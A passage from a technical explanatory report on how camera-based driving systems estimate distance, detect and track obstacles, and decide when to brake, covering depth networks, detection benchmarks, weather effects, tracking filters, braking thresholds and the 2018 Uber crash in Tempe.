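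A car with 2.8 m between its axles tilts by 0.2° when one end rises by only 1 cm. Braking pushes the front of the car down, which makes an obstacle seem further away unless the software corrects for the tilt. *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application from Mobileye, lists three main sources of error: the position of the object's bottom edge, the position of the horizon, and roads that aren't flat. Its method estimates the real width of the vehicle ahead over many frames. Because that width never changes, errors in single frames average out. The software then calculates the distance by comparing the real width with the vehicle's width in the latest image, which a small tilt hardly affects. *Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (2020) instead finds the horizon from the lane markings. Its typical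 (root-mean-square) error was between 6.1 and 7.3 m on three public driving datasets.

Software can also use the car's own movement. Objects beside the road shift sideways between frames, much as they do between the two images of a stereo pair, but an object straight ahead hardly shifts and only grows. If the car drives s metres between two frames and the object grows from h₁ to h₂ pixels, its distance at the second frame is

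Z = s·h₁/(h₂ − h₁)

As a car approaches at 100 km/h, the image of a half-metre box 62 m ahead grows from 18.5 to 20.9 pixels in a quarter of a second. The box is then 55 m away, but a quarter-pixel error in the measured growth can put the estimated distance anywhere between 50 and 62 m. The estimate also assumes that the object is stationary. For a moving object, the growth gives only the time to collision, which is often what the planner needs.

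### Learned depth

A depth network takes one image and outputs a distance for every pixel. It learns this from images with known distances, or from stereo pairs and video. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) investigated what one such network, MonoDepth, had learned by pasting cars into street scenes and changing either their size or their position. When they moved a car up the image without shrinking it, the estimated distance rose roughly as it should. When they shrank the car but left its lower edge in place, the distance didn't change. The network had learned the road-contact method, along with its weakness. When the horizon moved, the depth map reflected only 60% to 71% of the change.

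The researchers also pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road. The depth map showed flat road in their place, but both objects appeared once the researchers added a dark shadow underneath. They tested only one network, trained on one dataset, and current networks are much larger. Even so, *Towards Robust Driving Perception* (2026) found that general-purpose depth networks can silently miss small, distant road users in KITTI scenes. *Gamma-from-Mono* (2025) found that two recent networks flatten slopes and shallow bumps in the road. Such networks may well flatten low obstacles too.

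Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, measured how accuracy changes with distance. They recorded drives in three German cities with lidar that reaches beyond 400 m, then tested networks that had not been trained on these recordings. The table shows the share of pixels whose estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

| Method | 0–100 m | 100–200 m | Over 200 m |
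|---|---|---|---|
| UniDAC, one camera | 23.4% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Depth Anything 3, one camera | 51.1% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| MapAnything, one camera | 81.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| FoundationStereo, two cameras | 96.0% | 83.1% | 75.8% |

A factor of 1.25 is generous, since any estimate from 50 to 78 m counts as correct for a box at 62 m. The single-camera networks underestimated the distance to faraway objects, starting at around 75 to 125 m. Underestimates are more likely to cause early braking than a crash into the obstacle, though a planner that used these distances at motorway speed would brake early very often.

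Much of the error in learned depth is in scale. The network gets the shape of the scene right but makes everything too near or too far by the same factor. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recent networks on 4,406 indoor and outdoor images, counting an image as a failure if fewer than half its pixels were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The best network failed on 7.7% of images, averaged over seven datasets, and in 78.8% of all failures only the scale was wrong. One known length, such as the height of a car's camera above the road, would correct such an image. Of the two driving datasets, the best network failed on only 0.3% of images in KITTI, but on DDAD, which has longer distances, 35% of the results also had the wrong shape, which no single correction can repair.

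### Detection by learned classes

Depth alone doesn't show where one object ends and the next begins, so most systems also run a detector that finds particular kinds of object. For each of several thousand positions in the image, a typical detector outputs a box and a score for each class on a fixed list, such as car, lorry, pedestrian and cyclist. Detectors for driving also output the object's distance, its dimensions and the direction it faces.

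Several positions usually respond to the same car, so the software has to reduce their boxes to one. The standard procedure, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 40 × 40 pixel boxes, one shifted 8 pixels sideways from the other, share 1,280 pixels and cover 1,920. Their IoU is 0.67, so a limit of 0.5 deletes the box with the lower score. The same rule can delete the box of a pedestrian who is partly hidden behind another, which turns a correct detection into a missed one. Some newer detectors learn to output each object only once and skip this step.

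A detector trained on a fixed list of object classes learns to give low scores to anything that isn't on the list, because everything without a label in the training images counts as background. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) describes most deployed detectors as this kind, with no explicit way of handling road debris, fallen cargo or building materials. *2COOOL* (2025), a workshop paper on unexpected hazards, notes that the standard driving datasets also use a fixed set of classes and don't explicitly test how a system handles new obstacles.

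A fallen load may not belong to any of the detector's classes. An overturned truck does, but the roof or underside facing the traffic looks nothing like the rear ends in the training images, so its score for "lorry" may stay below the threshold. Huang describes single-camera systems as working in the order "detect first, then infer depth", so the software never estimates a distance for an object it hasn't recognised. The planner then receives the same list of objects as it would for an empty road.

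### Top-down networks

Cars with cameras on all sides increasingly combine the images before detecting objects. A network first turns each image into a grid of numerical features, then transfers these features to a map of the car's surroundings seen from above. In one common design, the network estimates how likely each possible distance is for each image position and spreads the features along the line of sight according to those likelihoods. In another, it calculates where each square of the map would appear in each camera's image and collects the features from there. A detector then finds objects on the finished map.

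A lorry that spans two camera views becomes one object on the map, and the software can line up maps from earlier frames by shifting them to account for the car's movement. The network is usually trained on three-dimensional boxes that people have drawn around objects in lidar recordings from the same drive, so it still has a fixed list of classes. It also still depends on learned distances, which, as Huang points out, may not hold for rare obstacles. Its typical mistake is to place an object in the right direction but at the wrong distance, because a wrong depth estimate moves the features along the line of sight.

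### Occupancy networks

An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cubes, or cells, and labels each one as empty or filled, usually with a class as well. An overturned truck should appear as a block of filled cells even if the network assigns it the wrong class.

To create the training signal, researchers usually combine lidar measurements from many frames of a recorded drive. They mark cells that contain measured points as filled and cells that the laser beams passed through as empty, and the network learns to predict the filled and empty cells from the images alone. *LetOccVote* (2026) describes a method that uses two other networks instead of lidar. One labels the objects in each image, and the other, Metric3D-v2, estimates their distance. This is cheaper, but mistakes in the automatic labels can carry over to the occupancy network. Jiang and colleagues found that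 Metric3D-v2 had almost no overall bias on five datasets but overestimated distances by nearly 50% on a sixth.

The resolution is coarse. *Dr.Occ* (2026) uses a common benchmark, Occ3D-nuScenes, which divides an area of 80 × 80 m around the car, 6.4 m high, into cells 0.4 m wide. A half-metre box fills only one or two cells in each direction, and a piece of exhaust pipe fills a fraction of one. The area ends 40 m ahead of the car. With the half-second delay and 8 m/s² braking used earlier, a car can stop within that distance from at most about 78 km/h. SurroundOcc, the benchmark that *RayOcc* (2026) uses, has half-metre cells and extends to 50 m, which raises the maximum speed to about 88 km/h. A good score on either benchmark therefore doesn't show that a network would detect the box in time on a motorway.

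Both benchmarks use IoU again, this time counting cells. The score is the number of correctly filled cells divided by that number plus the false alarms and the misses. Researchers report it once for all filled cells together and once as an average over the classes (mIoU). If a network places a car 11 cells long one cell too far away, 10 of 12 layers of cells still match, an IoU of 83%. The same 0.4 m error with an object one cell long gives an IoU of zero, although it would hardly affect the planner. The benchmark adds up the cells of all frames, so such a small object makes almost no difference to the overall score, and a network could miss every box on the road and still score well.

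The scoring rules also miss some errors. According to *CGOcc* (2026), they count only cells that the cameras can see, so a network is not penalized for filling the hidden space behind a surface. To judge visible surfaces better, some researchers trace lines of sight outwards and compare the predicted and true distances at which each line first meets a filled cell. *SuperOcc* (2026) averages this score over tolerances of 1, 2 and 4 m. The "others" category is the most relevant to obstacles outside the usual classes, but *LetOccVote* notes that some teams leave it out of the class average because it is poorly defined.

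Occupancy networks can detect an obstacle without classifying it, but they still learn from examples. If the training drives contained few loads lying on the road, the network may not mark the right cells as occupied when one appears.

### Detectors for unfamiliar objects

Another approach is to search the image for anything that doesn't belong on a road. PixOOD, one of the leading methods, stores typical examples of familiar things such as road, car and building, compares each small patch of the image with them, and marks a patch as unfamiliar if it fits none of them well. Other methods train a network on street scenes with foreign objects pasted in. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that this teaches the network to look for odd textures, so it may overlook familiar street objects, such as a traffic cone or a rubbish bin, in the driving lane. They built over 6,000 training images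 in which ordinary roadside objects stand on the road.

Researchers usually report two figures for these detectors. Average precision summarises precision over all possible thresholds. The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of ordinary pixels that the software marks as unfamiliar when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. Mu and colleagues compare results on two benchmarks. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan shows objects on the road ahead, and Fishyscapes Lost & Found uses the Daimler recordings of small debris.

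| Detector | Average precision, obstacle track | False-positive rate, obstacle track | Average precision, Lost & Found | False-positive rate, Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 5.0% | 12.7% | not given | not given |
| RbA (2023) | 91.8% | 0.5% | 70.8% | 6.3% |
| UNO (2024) | 93.2% | 0.2% | 74.8% | 2.7% |
| PixOOD | 88.9% | 0.3% | 93.6% | 0.5% |
| LARAD | 90.6% | 0.07% | 77.8% | 11.6% |

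Progress since 2022 has been large, but LARAD's false-positive rate is over 160 times higher on Lost & Found than on the other benchmark. Its designers attribute this to the method's reliance on context, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects. Even at the lowest rates, the tracker still has to filter out false positives. If the road fills 500,000 pixels of an image, a rate of 0.07% produces 350 false-positive pixels, about as many as a half-metre box covers at 62 m.

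The benchmarks also score only part of the image. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, ran a smaller version of PixOOD on the Daimler recordings. The false-positive rate was 1.81% when they scored only the road and pavement, as the benchmark does, and 70.49% when they scored the whole image. A car can ignore most of the extra false alarms by checking only its own path, but it then depends on another program to find the road. If an obstacle covers the edge of the road, that program may remove it along with the background.

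De Martino and colleagues moved the scoring step to the graphics processor, which raised the speed on a computer suitable for vehicles from about 4 to 16 images a second. Compiling the whole program for that hardware then raised it to 75, but with images only 640 pixels wide. At that width, a half-metre box 62 m from the Daimler cameras would span about 6 pixels, less than half the width of the patches that the network compares. The system is fast enough for a car, but probably not at the resolution needed on a motorway.

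### What bad visibility does to an image

All these methods need differences in brightness or colour between the obstacle and its surroundings. Fog reduces them because its droplets scatter light from the obstacle out of the line of sight and scatter daylight into it. The remaining contrast falls exponentially with distance:

C = C₀·e^(−3Z/V)

C₀ is the contrast in clear air, and V is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 100 m, a box at 62 m keeps 16% of its contrast, so a box that is 20% darker than the road in clear air appears about 3% darker. The detector usually misses the box or detects it too late.

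In the dark, the camera collects less light, and random variation makes up a larger share of the signal. A pixel that records 10,000 photons varies by about 100, or 1%, but a pixel that records 100 varies by 10%, which is enough to hide a dark box on dark asphalt. Headlamp light falls with the square of the distance, so the road at 60 m receives a quarter of the light it receives at 30 m. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the image. If the car turns at 10° a second, a 30-millisecond exposure smears each point over about 12 pixels of a Daimler image. Darkness therefore mostly causes missed detections, though noise and bright reflections on a dark road can also cause false alarms.

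Glare from a low sun or oncoming headlamps drives some pixels to their maximum value, which destroys any detail there. Light scattered inside the lens also brightens the rest of the image and lowers its contrast. Both effects hide obstacles. Glare also causes some false alarms, because the lens can produce bright spots and streaks that a detector may report as objects.

Raindrops on the windscreen bend light and blur parts of the scene, and spray from other vehicles hides what is behind it. Both mainly cause missed detections. A wet road also reflects lights and vehicles, and a reflection may look like an object. Dust, steam and exhaust clouds cause both missed and false detections, since they hide what is behind them and a dense cloud with a sharp edge can look solid. An occupancy network may have particular trouble with a cloud, because the cloud fills space even though a car can drive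 through it.

Dirt on a lens hides the same part of the image in every frame, so the tracker can't fill the gap from earlier frames for long. This usually causes missed detections. If the detector mistakes a dark smear for an object, the false alarm may also persist. But the smear doesn't grow in the image as the car moves toward the supposed object, and software can use this to reject it.

*FuzzRisk* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured how degraded images affect PGD, a single-camera detector, focusing on objects within 20 m. A detection counted as correct only if its box sufficiently overlapped the real one and its distance was within 20%. PGD's recall was 0.48 on normal nuScenes images, 0.23 with simulated snow and 0.21 with added image noise. The paper also tested a method that searches a depth map for objects without using object classes. Its recall was lower than PGD's on normal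 images (0.37) but higher in snow (0.28) and noise (0.24). Simulated snow only roughly approximates real snow, and both methods used the same degraded image.

### Networks that go from image to path

Some newer systems have no separate detector. An image-to-trajectory network, also called an end-to-end network, takes camera images and outputs a series of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds. It learns mainly by imitating recorded human drives. Some of these networks, such as UniAD, also output a list of objects, but others output only the path.

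Without a list of detected objects, it is hard to say what a missed detection is. If the path runs straight through a wooden box, the network may have picked up no trace of the box, treated it as a shadow, or registered an obstacle but learned no response because boxes are so rare in the recorded drives. The output is the same in each case. Engineers can test whether the box affects the path by removing it from the image. If it has no effect, that isn't necessarily an error, since a good driver wouldn't react to a box 300 m away either. To count missed detections, engineers therefore have to decide first how the car should have responded, and at what distance.

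The alternative is to count results, such as how often the planned path crosses occupied space. Schwarzkopf and colleagues did this for 483 samples from their German recordings, looking 3 seconds ahead. They also measured the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. For comparison, they included a simple rule that uses no images and assumes the car keeps its current velocity.

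| Method | Average distance from the driver's path | Paths without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity, no images | 1.39 m | 87.8% |
| UniAD | 2.32 m | 89.2% |
| Epona, best version | 1.83 m | 95.7% |
| LTF, cameras only | 0.94 m | 95.7% |
| DiffusionDrive, cameras and lidar | 0.87 m | 97.5% |

The constant-velocity rule came closer to the driver's path than any network that didn't receive the car's current speed and acceleration as direct input. Over 3 seconds, the path depends mostly on how the car is already moving, so closeness to the driver's path is weak evidence that a network responds to obstacles.

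The collision figures are more useful, but the same rule avoided a collision in about 424 of the 483 samples without using any camera images. Only the other 59 or so samples could show that a network had failed to respond to an obstacle in the car's path. The car in these tests also never followed the planned path, so the tests can't show whether a network that reacted late would have recovered in the next frame or hit the obstacle.

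## How detections become a decision to brake

Cars rarely brake based on a single frame. A tracking program first collects evidence over several frames, and a braking rule then compares the car's distance from the obstacle with the distance it needs to stop. How long a system should wait for evidence depends on how often errors repeat from frame to frame and whether a driver is there to step in.

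### Following an object from frame to frame

For every new frame, the tracker predicts where each known object should now be, matches the new detections to these predictions, and updates each track with its match.

Most trackers predict and update with a Kalman filter, which weighs a prediction against a new measurement according to how uncertain each one is. For a wooden box ahead, the filter stores a distance, a closing speed and the uncertainty of both. Suppose the last estimate was 63.4 m, closing at 27.8 m/s. A thirtieth of a second later the box should be 62.5 m away, but the new frame puts it at 64.5 m. The filter calculates

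K = P/(P + R)

new distance = prediction + K·(measurement − prediction)

where P is the square of the prediction's typical error and R the square of the measurement's. If these errors are 1 m and 2 m, K is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the new estimate is 62.9 m. Its typical error drops to 0.9 m. The filter corrects the speed in a similar way, raising it when the box keeps turning up nearer than predicted.

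With a 2 m error in each stereo distance measurement, two measurements a quarter of a second apart give a speed error of about 11 m/s. Fitting a straight line through a full second of measurements at 30 frames a second reduces the speed error to about 1.2 m/s, but only if the errors in different frames are independent. If the stereo pair is misaligned, the errors are not independent, and the filter's calculated uncertainty shrinks even though the distance stays wrong.

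The tracker also has to match detections to tracks. The camera system in *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2021) assigns each detection to the track whose outline it overlaps most in the image. Matching this way is harder for small objects. If a bump tilts the car by 0.2°, the image from one of the Daimler cameras shifts by 8 pixels. A half-metre box at 62 m is only 18.5 pixels tall, so its old and new outlines would have an intersection over union of 0.4. A tracker that required 0.5 would start a new track and begin counting again.

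Other trackers compare positions on the road. *Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion and Object Tracking for Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes one that uses the Hungarian method, which finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. Suppose two tracked objects are predicted to be at 40 m and 43 m, and the new detections are at 42 m and 46 m. Pairing the closest two first matches the 43 m prediction with the 42 m detection and leaves 40 with 46, a total distance of 7 m. The Hungarian method matches 40 with 42 and 43 with 46, a total of 5 m. The first pairing would make one object appear to jump 6 m in a thirtieth of a second, which would badly distort its estimated speed.

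The racing system also deletes every detection outside the mapped track before matching. This removes many false alarms on a closed circuit. On a public road, the same filter would delete the detection of a pedestrian who is about to step off the pavement.

### Confirming a track and dropping it

A new track may come from a false alarm, so most systems give it a trial period before relying on it. The night-time system reports an object only after detecting it in at least five frames, and only if its confidence is above 0.5. The self-driving car in *aUToTrack* (2019) starts a track for every detection but deletes it if the detector misses the object in a single frame during this period. After the trial period, the car keeps the track until the detector misses the object in five frames in a row.

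After an object's last detection, the filter runs on predictions alone, and its uncertainty grows until the tracker deletes the object. The number of missed frames allowed before deletion varies widely between systems. The night-time system deletes an object after three, while the tracker in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does so after nine, and five more missed frames then lead to a crash with the stopped car ahead. A higher limit lets the tracker keep an object through longer gaps in detection, but the car may also brake for a vehicle that has already turned off the road.

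In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the longest stretch without a detection affected collisions much more than the average detection rate did. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate until that rate reached about 75%, then levelled off. A detector that misses every fourth frame can therefore be safer than one that finds the object in 95% of frames but loses it for a full second.

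### Three frames in a row

A detector that runs at 30 frames a second processes 108,000 frames in an hour of driving. If it reported a false obstacle in the car's path in one frame out of 1,000, and the car braked for every detection, the car would brake unnecessarily 108 times an hour.

A car can be programmed to brake only after three detections in a row. If each frame has a 0.001 chance of a false detection and the errors are independent, the chance that three particular frames are all wrong is 0.001³, or one in a billion. With 108,000 possible starting points an hour, that makes about 0.0001 false triggers an hour, or one in roughly 9,000 hours. The delay in braking seems small for such a large improvement, at two frames, or 0.07 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 1.9 m.

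Requiring several detections in a row adds more delay for objects that the detector often misses. If it finds a distant box in only half the frames, it needs 14 frames on average to get three detections in a row, compared with two frames for a single detection. The extra 12 frames take 0.4 seconds, in which the car travels 11 m.

A more forgiving rule, three detections in any five frames, raises the chance of confirming the same faint box within the first five frames from 25% to 50%. It also allows six times as many false triggers, but they would still be rare, at about one every 1,500 hours. All these figures assume that each frame is an independent test.

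### Errors that repeat

Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a detector that mistakes a bridge's shadow for an obstacle in one frame will probably do so in the next 20. The same is true when it places an overhead sign at road height. Requiring three detections in a row before braking therefore does little to filter out these errors.

Suppose 1% of the false detections come from objects that the detector misreads for a full second at a time. The other 99% are random, and the filter removes almost all of them. The 1% amounts to about one frame an hour, or one event of 30 frames every 28 hours. Every such event passes the filter, so the car brakes unnecessarily once every 28 hours instead of once every 9,000. Requiring ten frames in a row would use up 8 m of road and prevent none of these events.

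Tracking can make a repeated error look more certain. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a lidar detector that misidentified a jumble of roadside objects, including a bicycle, a signpost and barrier poles, as a car. The detector's confidence was only about 0.15, but in a simplified calculation that treats every frame as independent evidence, four such detections in a row give a probability of 0.998 that the object exists.

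The same assumption makes a tracker drop real objects too soon. In another of their scenes, the detector missed a distant car for three frames. If a tracker started with a 99.9% probability that the car was there and assumed independent misses with a 5% chance each, it would lower that probability to 11%. If it allowed for misses coming in runs, the probability would stay at about 88%.

Motro and Ghosh built a tracker that also keeps a record of objects that are probably false. It relies on the detector's scores and on the observations that false objects rarely move and tend to vanish when the car sees them from a new angle. On ten recorded drives from KITTI, this raised a standard tracking score, which penalizes misses, false alarms and mixed-up identities, from 60.6 to 74.7 with a weak detector and from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong one.

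These clues work best for moving traffic. A box lying in the lane doesn't move either, and the camera on a car driving straight at it views it from almost the same angle until the car is very close. A tracker that gives less weight to stationary detections may therefore raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the obstacles that are hardest to detect.

For safety analysis, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose judging sequences of errors instead of single frames. They define a pattern, such as an object within 20 m going undetected in at least 30% of frames, and link it to a situation where it would be dangerous. In one example, a car waiting to turn left across traffic pulls out if a run of errors hides the oncoming vehicle for long enough, whereas a single missed frame may have no effect.

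### When to brake

Once a tracked object lies on the car's path, the software has to judge how urgent the situation is. Time to collision is the simplest measure, but it doesn't account for how hard the car would have to brake. Stopping for a stationary obstacle 2.2 seconds away requires braking at 8 m/s² from 100 km/h, which is close to the limit of the tyres, but only about 4 m/s² from 50 km/h.

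The required deceleration includes this difference. For an obstacle at distance Z that is standing still or moving at a constant speed, with closing speed v and delay t, it is

a_req = v²/(2·(Z − v·t))

At 100 km/h, with a half-second delay and a stationary box, it rises quickly as the car approaches:

| Distance to the box | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 5.4 s | 2.8 m/s² |
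| 100 m | 3.6 s | 4.5 m/s² |
| 75 m | 2.7 s | 6.3 m/s² |
| 62 m | 2.2 s | 8.0 m/s² |
| 50 m | 1.8 s | 10.7 m/s² |

The last moment to brake comes when the required deceleration reaches the most the car can manage. The last moment to steer usually comes later at high speed. To move sideways by y metres with a lateral acceleration a_y, a car needs roughly

t = √(2y/a_y)

Moving 1.5 m sideways at 5 m/s² to clear the box takes 0.77 seconds at any speed. At 100 km/h the car covers 22 m in that time, while braking to a stop takes 48 m. The two distances are equal at about 45 km/h, and below that speed a car can still stop when it is too late to swerve. A real car needs somewhat more room to steer because its lateral acceleration takes time to build up.

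This makes it hard for AEB to decide when to brake. A driver who is 40 m from the box at 100 km/h may be about to change lanes, and hard braking at that point would be a nuisance or a danger. If the system waits until the driver can no longer steer around the box, braking is clearly justified but too late to prevent a collision. Braking at 8 m/s² from 22 m away, even with no delay, leaves an impact speed of about 74 km/h.

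Engineers soften this choice by responding in stages. A system might warn the driver when the required deceleration passes 4 m/s², brake partially at 6 m/s² and brake fully at 8 m/s². At 100 km/h, these stages begin 110 m, 78 m and 62 m from the box. The driver gets 1.7 seconds between the warning and full braking, slightly more than a typical reaction time. A false alarm that disappears within the first second causes only a chime.

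*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a 2024 regulation from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, describes a similar sequence. An AEB system warns the driver, brakes if the driver doesn't, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently to avoid the crash.

### A minimum distance to the vehicle ahead

The rules so far are for emergencies. A car that drives itself also needs a rule for how much room to leave in ordinary traffic, where the vehicle ahead might brake at any moment. At Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The first is that a car must not hit another from behind, and they turned it into a formula:

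d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + a_accel·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within set limits. The front car brakes as hard as b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a_accel throughout its response time and then brakes at no less than b_min. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

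Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a_accel = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car would cover 14.1 m during its response time and 69.0 m while braking, and the front car would cover 48.2 m. The minimum following distance is therefore 34.9 m, or about 1.3 seconds of driving at that speed.

When the gap falls below this value, the rear car may continue as before for the response time, then must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formally verified this rule and another for two cars driving towards each other in the same lane.

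The minimum distance depends heavily on the assumed limits. If the rear car had to allow for a front car that could stop instantly, the last term would vanish and the minimum distance would grow to 83 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would make normal traffic impossible, and they want regulators to set the values. Setting b_max too low shortens the distance, but the guarantee no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than that limit.

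The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety proof also assumes that the distance and both speeds are correct. If the tracker overestimates the front car's speed by 3 m/s, the calculated minimum distance in the example falls from 35 m to 24 m, and the car follows 11 m too closely. If the detector misses the front car, the software has no gap to check.

### Why driver-assistance systems brake late

An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system backs up a driver who should already be braking. Unnecessary braking can cause a crash with the vehicle behind or lead drivers to switch the system off. NHTSA may consider a vehicle with excessive false activations to have a safety defect.

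A comparison of expected harm shows how these points affect the decision. Let P be the probability that the obstacle is real, L the harm from not braking for a real one, and U the harm from braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice if P·L is greater than (1 − P)·U, that is, if

P > U/(U + L)

Suppose that failing to brake for a real obstacle does 100 times as much harm as braking unnecessarily. A car with nobody at the wheel should then brake whenever the probability that the obstacle is real is above about 1%. If an attentive driver would avoid 95% of these crashes anyway, failing to brake does, on average, only 5 times as much harm as braking unnecessarily, and the system should brake only if the probability is above about 17%.

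The earlier detector produced a false trigger long enough to pass the filter once every 28 hours. If a car meets a real box in its lane once in 500 hours of driving, there are about 18 such false triggers for each real box, so a confirmed track has about a 5% chance of being real, which falls between the two values above. With these invented but plausible numbers, the driver-assistance system should not brake, but the driverless car should, even though both have the same cameras and the same track.

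In tests of real systems, reducing false alarms can mean missing many more real targets. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) reports two sets of results for the same 159 real targets. In the first, the system detected 158 targets and raised 80 false alarms; in the second, it missed 29 targets and raised 24 false alarms. With a driver as backup, many engineers would prefer the second result.

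The weak point in this reasoning is the 95% figure, which applies to an attentive driver. Drivers may become less attentive as the system improves, so a setting that made sense when the system only backed up the driver can become dangerous once the driver relies on it.

Without a driver, braking at 1% isn't satisfactory either, because an emergency stop every 28 hours would be hard on passengers and on the traffic behind. Braking gently gives the car more time to gather evidence. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h has a doubtful track 100 m ahead and needs another second of evidence. If it holds its speed for that second, it will be 10 m from the last point at which it can stop. If it brakes at 2 m/s² instead, it will be 19 m from that point. If the obstacle turns out to be a shadow, the car has lost 7 km/h.

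NHTSA also regards light braking as a small risk. Its false-alarm tests allow a system to add up to 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration. Consumer Reports asked for a limit of zero, arguing that passengers notice 0.25 g and that it could confuse the driver. The agency replied that braking below this level is unlikely to lead to a crash. The risk of hard braking is less settled. In a November 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA proposed delaying the rule and asked for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking.

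### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo with a lidar, eight radars and 11 cameras, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with an operator in the driver's seat. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 m away. Because the sensors detected her that early, the crash is evidence about tracking and braking decisions, and much less about cameras.

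The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", and it predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. When the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new, with no known speed, and often as stationary. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and it never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

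| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other in turn | along the next lane or stationary | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
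| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path | plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path | emergency, braking on hold |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's path | warning sound, plans gradual slowing |

The pedestrian was walking steadily across the road. A tracker that kept her past positions, regardless of the class assigned to her, would have measured her sideways speed and could have predicted that she would enter the car's lane. The car was a little under 50 m away 2.6 seconds before impact. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², it could have stopped in 38 m.

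Uber's software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required more than 7 m/s² of deceleration or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added this pause because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The software didn't alert the operator when the pause began. If full braking could no longer prevent the crash after the pause, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

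The one-second hold used up most of the 1.2 seconds left before impact, but removing it alone would not have helped much, because deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². The late recognition of the danger did more harm than the hold, and both resulted from rules Uber had chosen.

The operator was supposed to catch such failures. She had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds and looked up about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Like AEB designers, Uber relied on an attentive driver in its reasoning about false alarms, but its car was doing all of the driving.

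The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank two competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. The car would have avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

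A car with only cameras might have had less time. In the forward camera's recording, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, when the car was about 37 m away. Software can sometimes detect an object before a viewer can see it in a recording, but the car would have had little distance left in which to confirm a track.

Uber changed both rules after the crash. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second hold, raised the jerk limit (how quickly deceleration can increase) to 20 m/s³, and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the impact. In Uber's simulation, the new software classified the woman correctly at 88 m and started to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

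Uber also reported that the car braked hard for false alarms no more often than before. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). With a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 13 m to stop from that speed and 35 m from 45 mph. The slower car can wait for a clearer view and several more frames before deciding. Uber's result therefore doesn't show how often the same software would have braked unnecessarily at the speed of the Tempe crash.

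## How missed and late detections cause collisions

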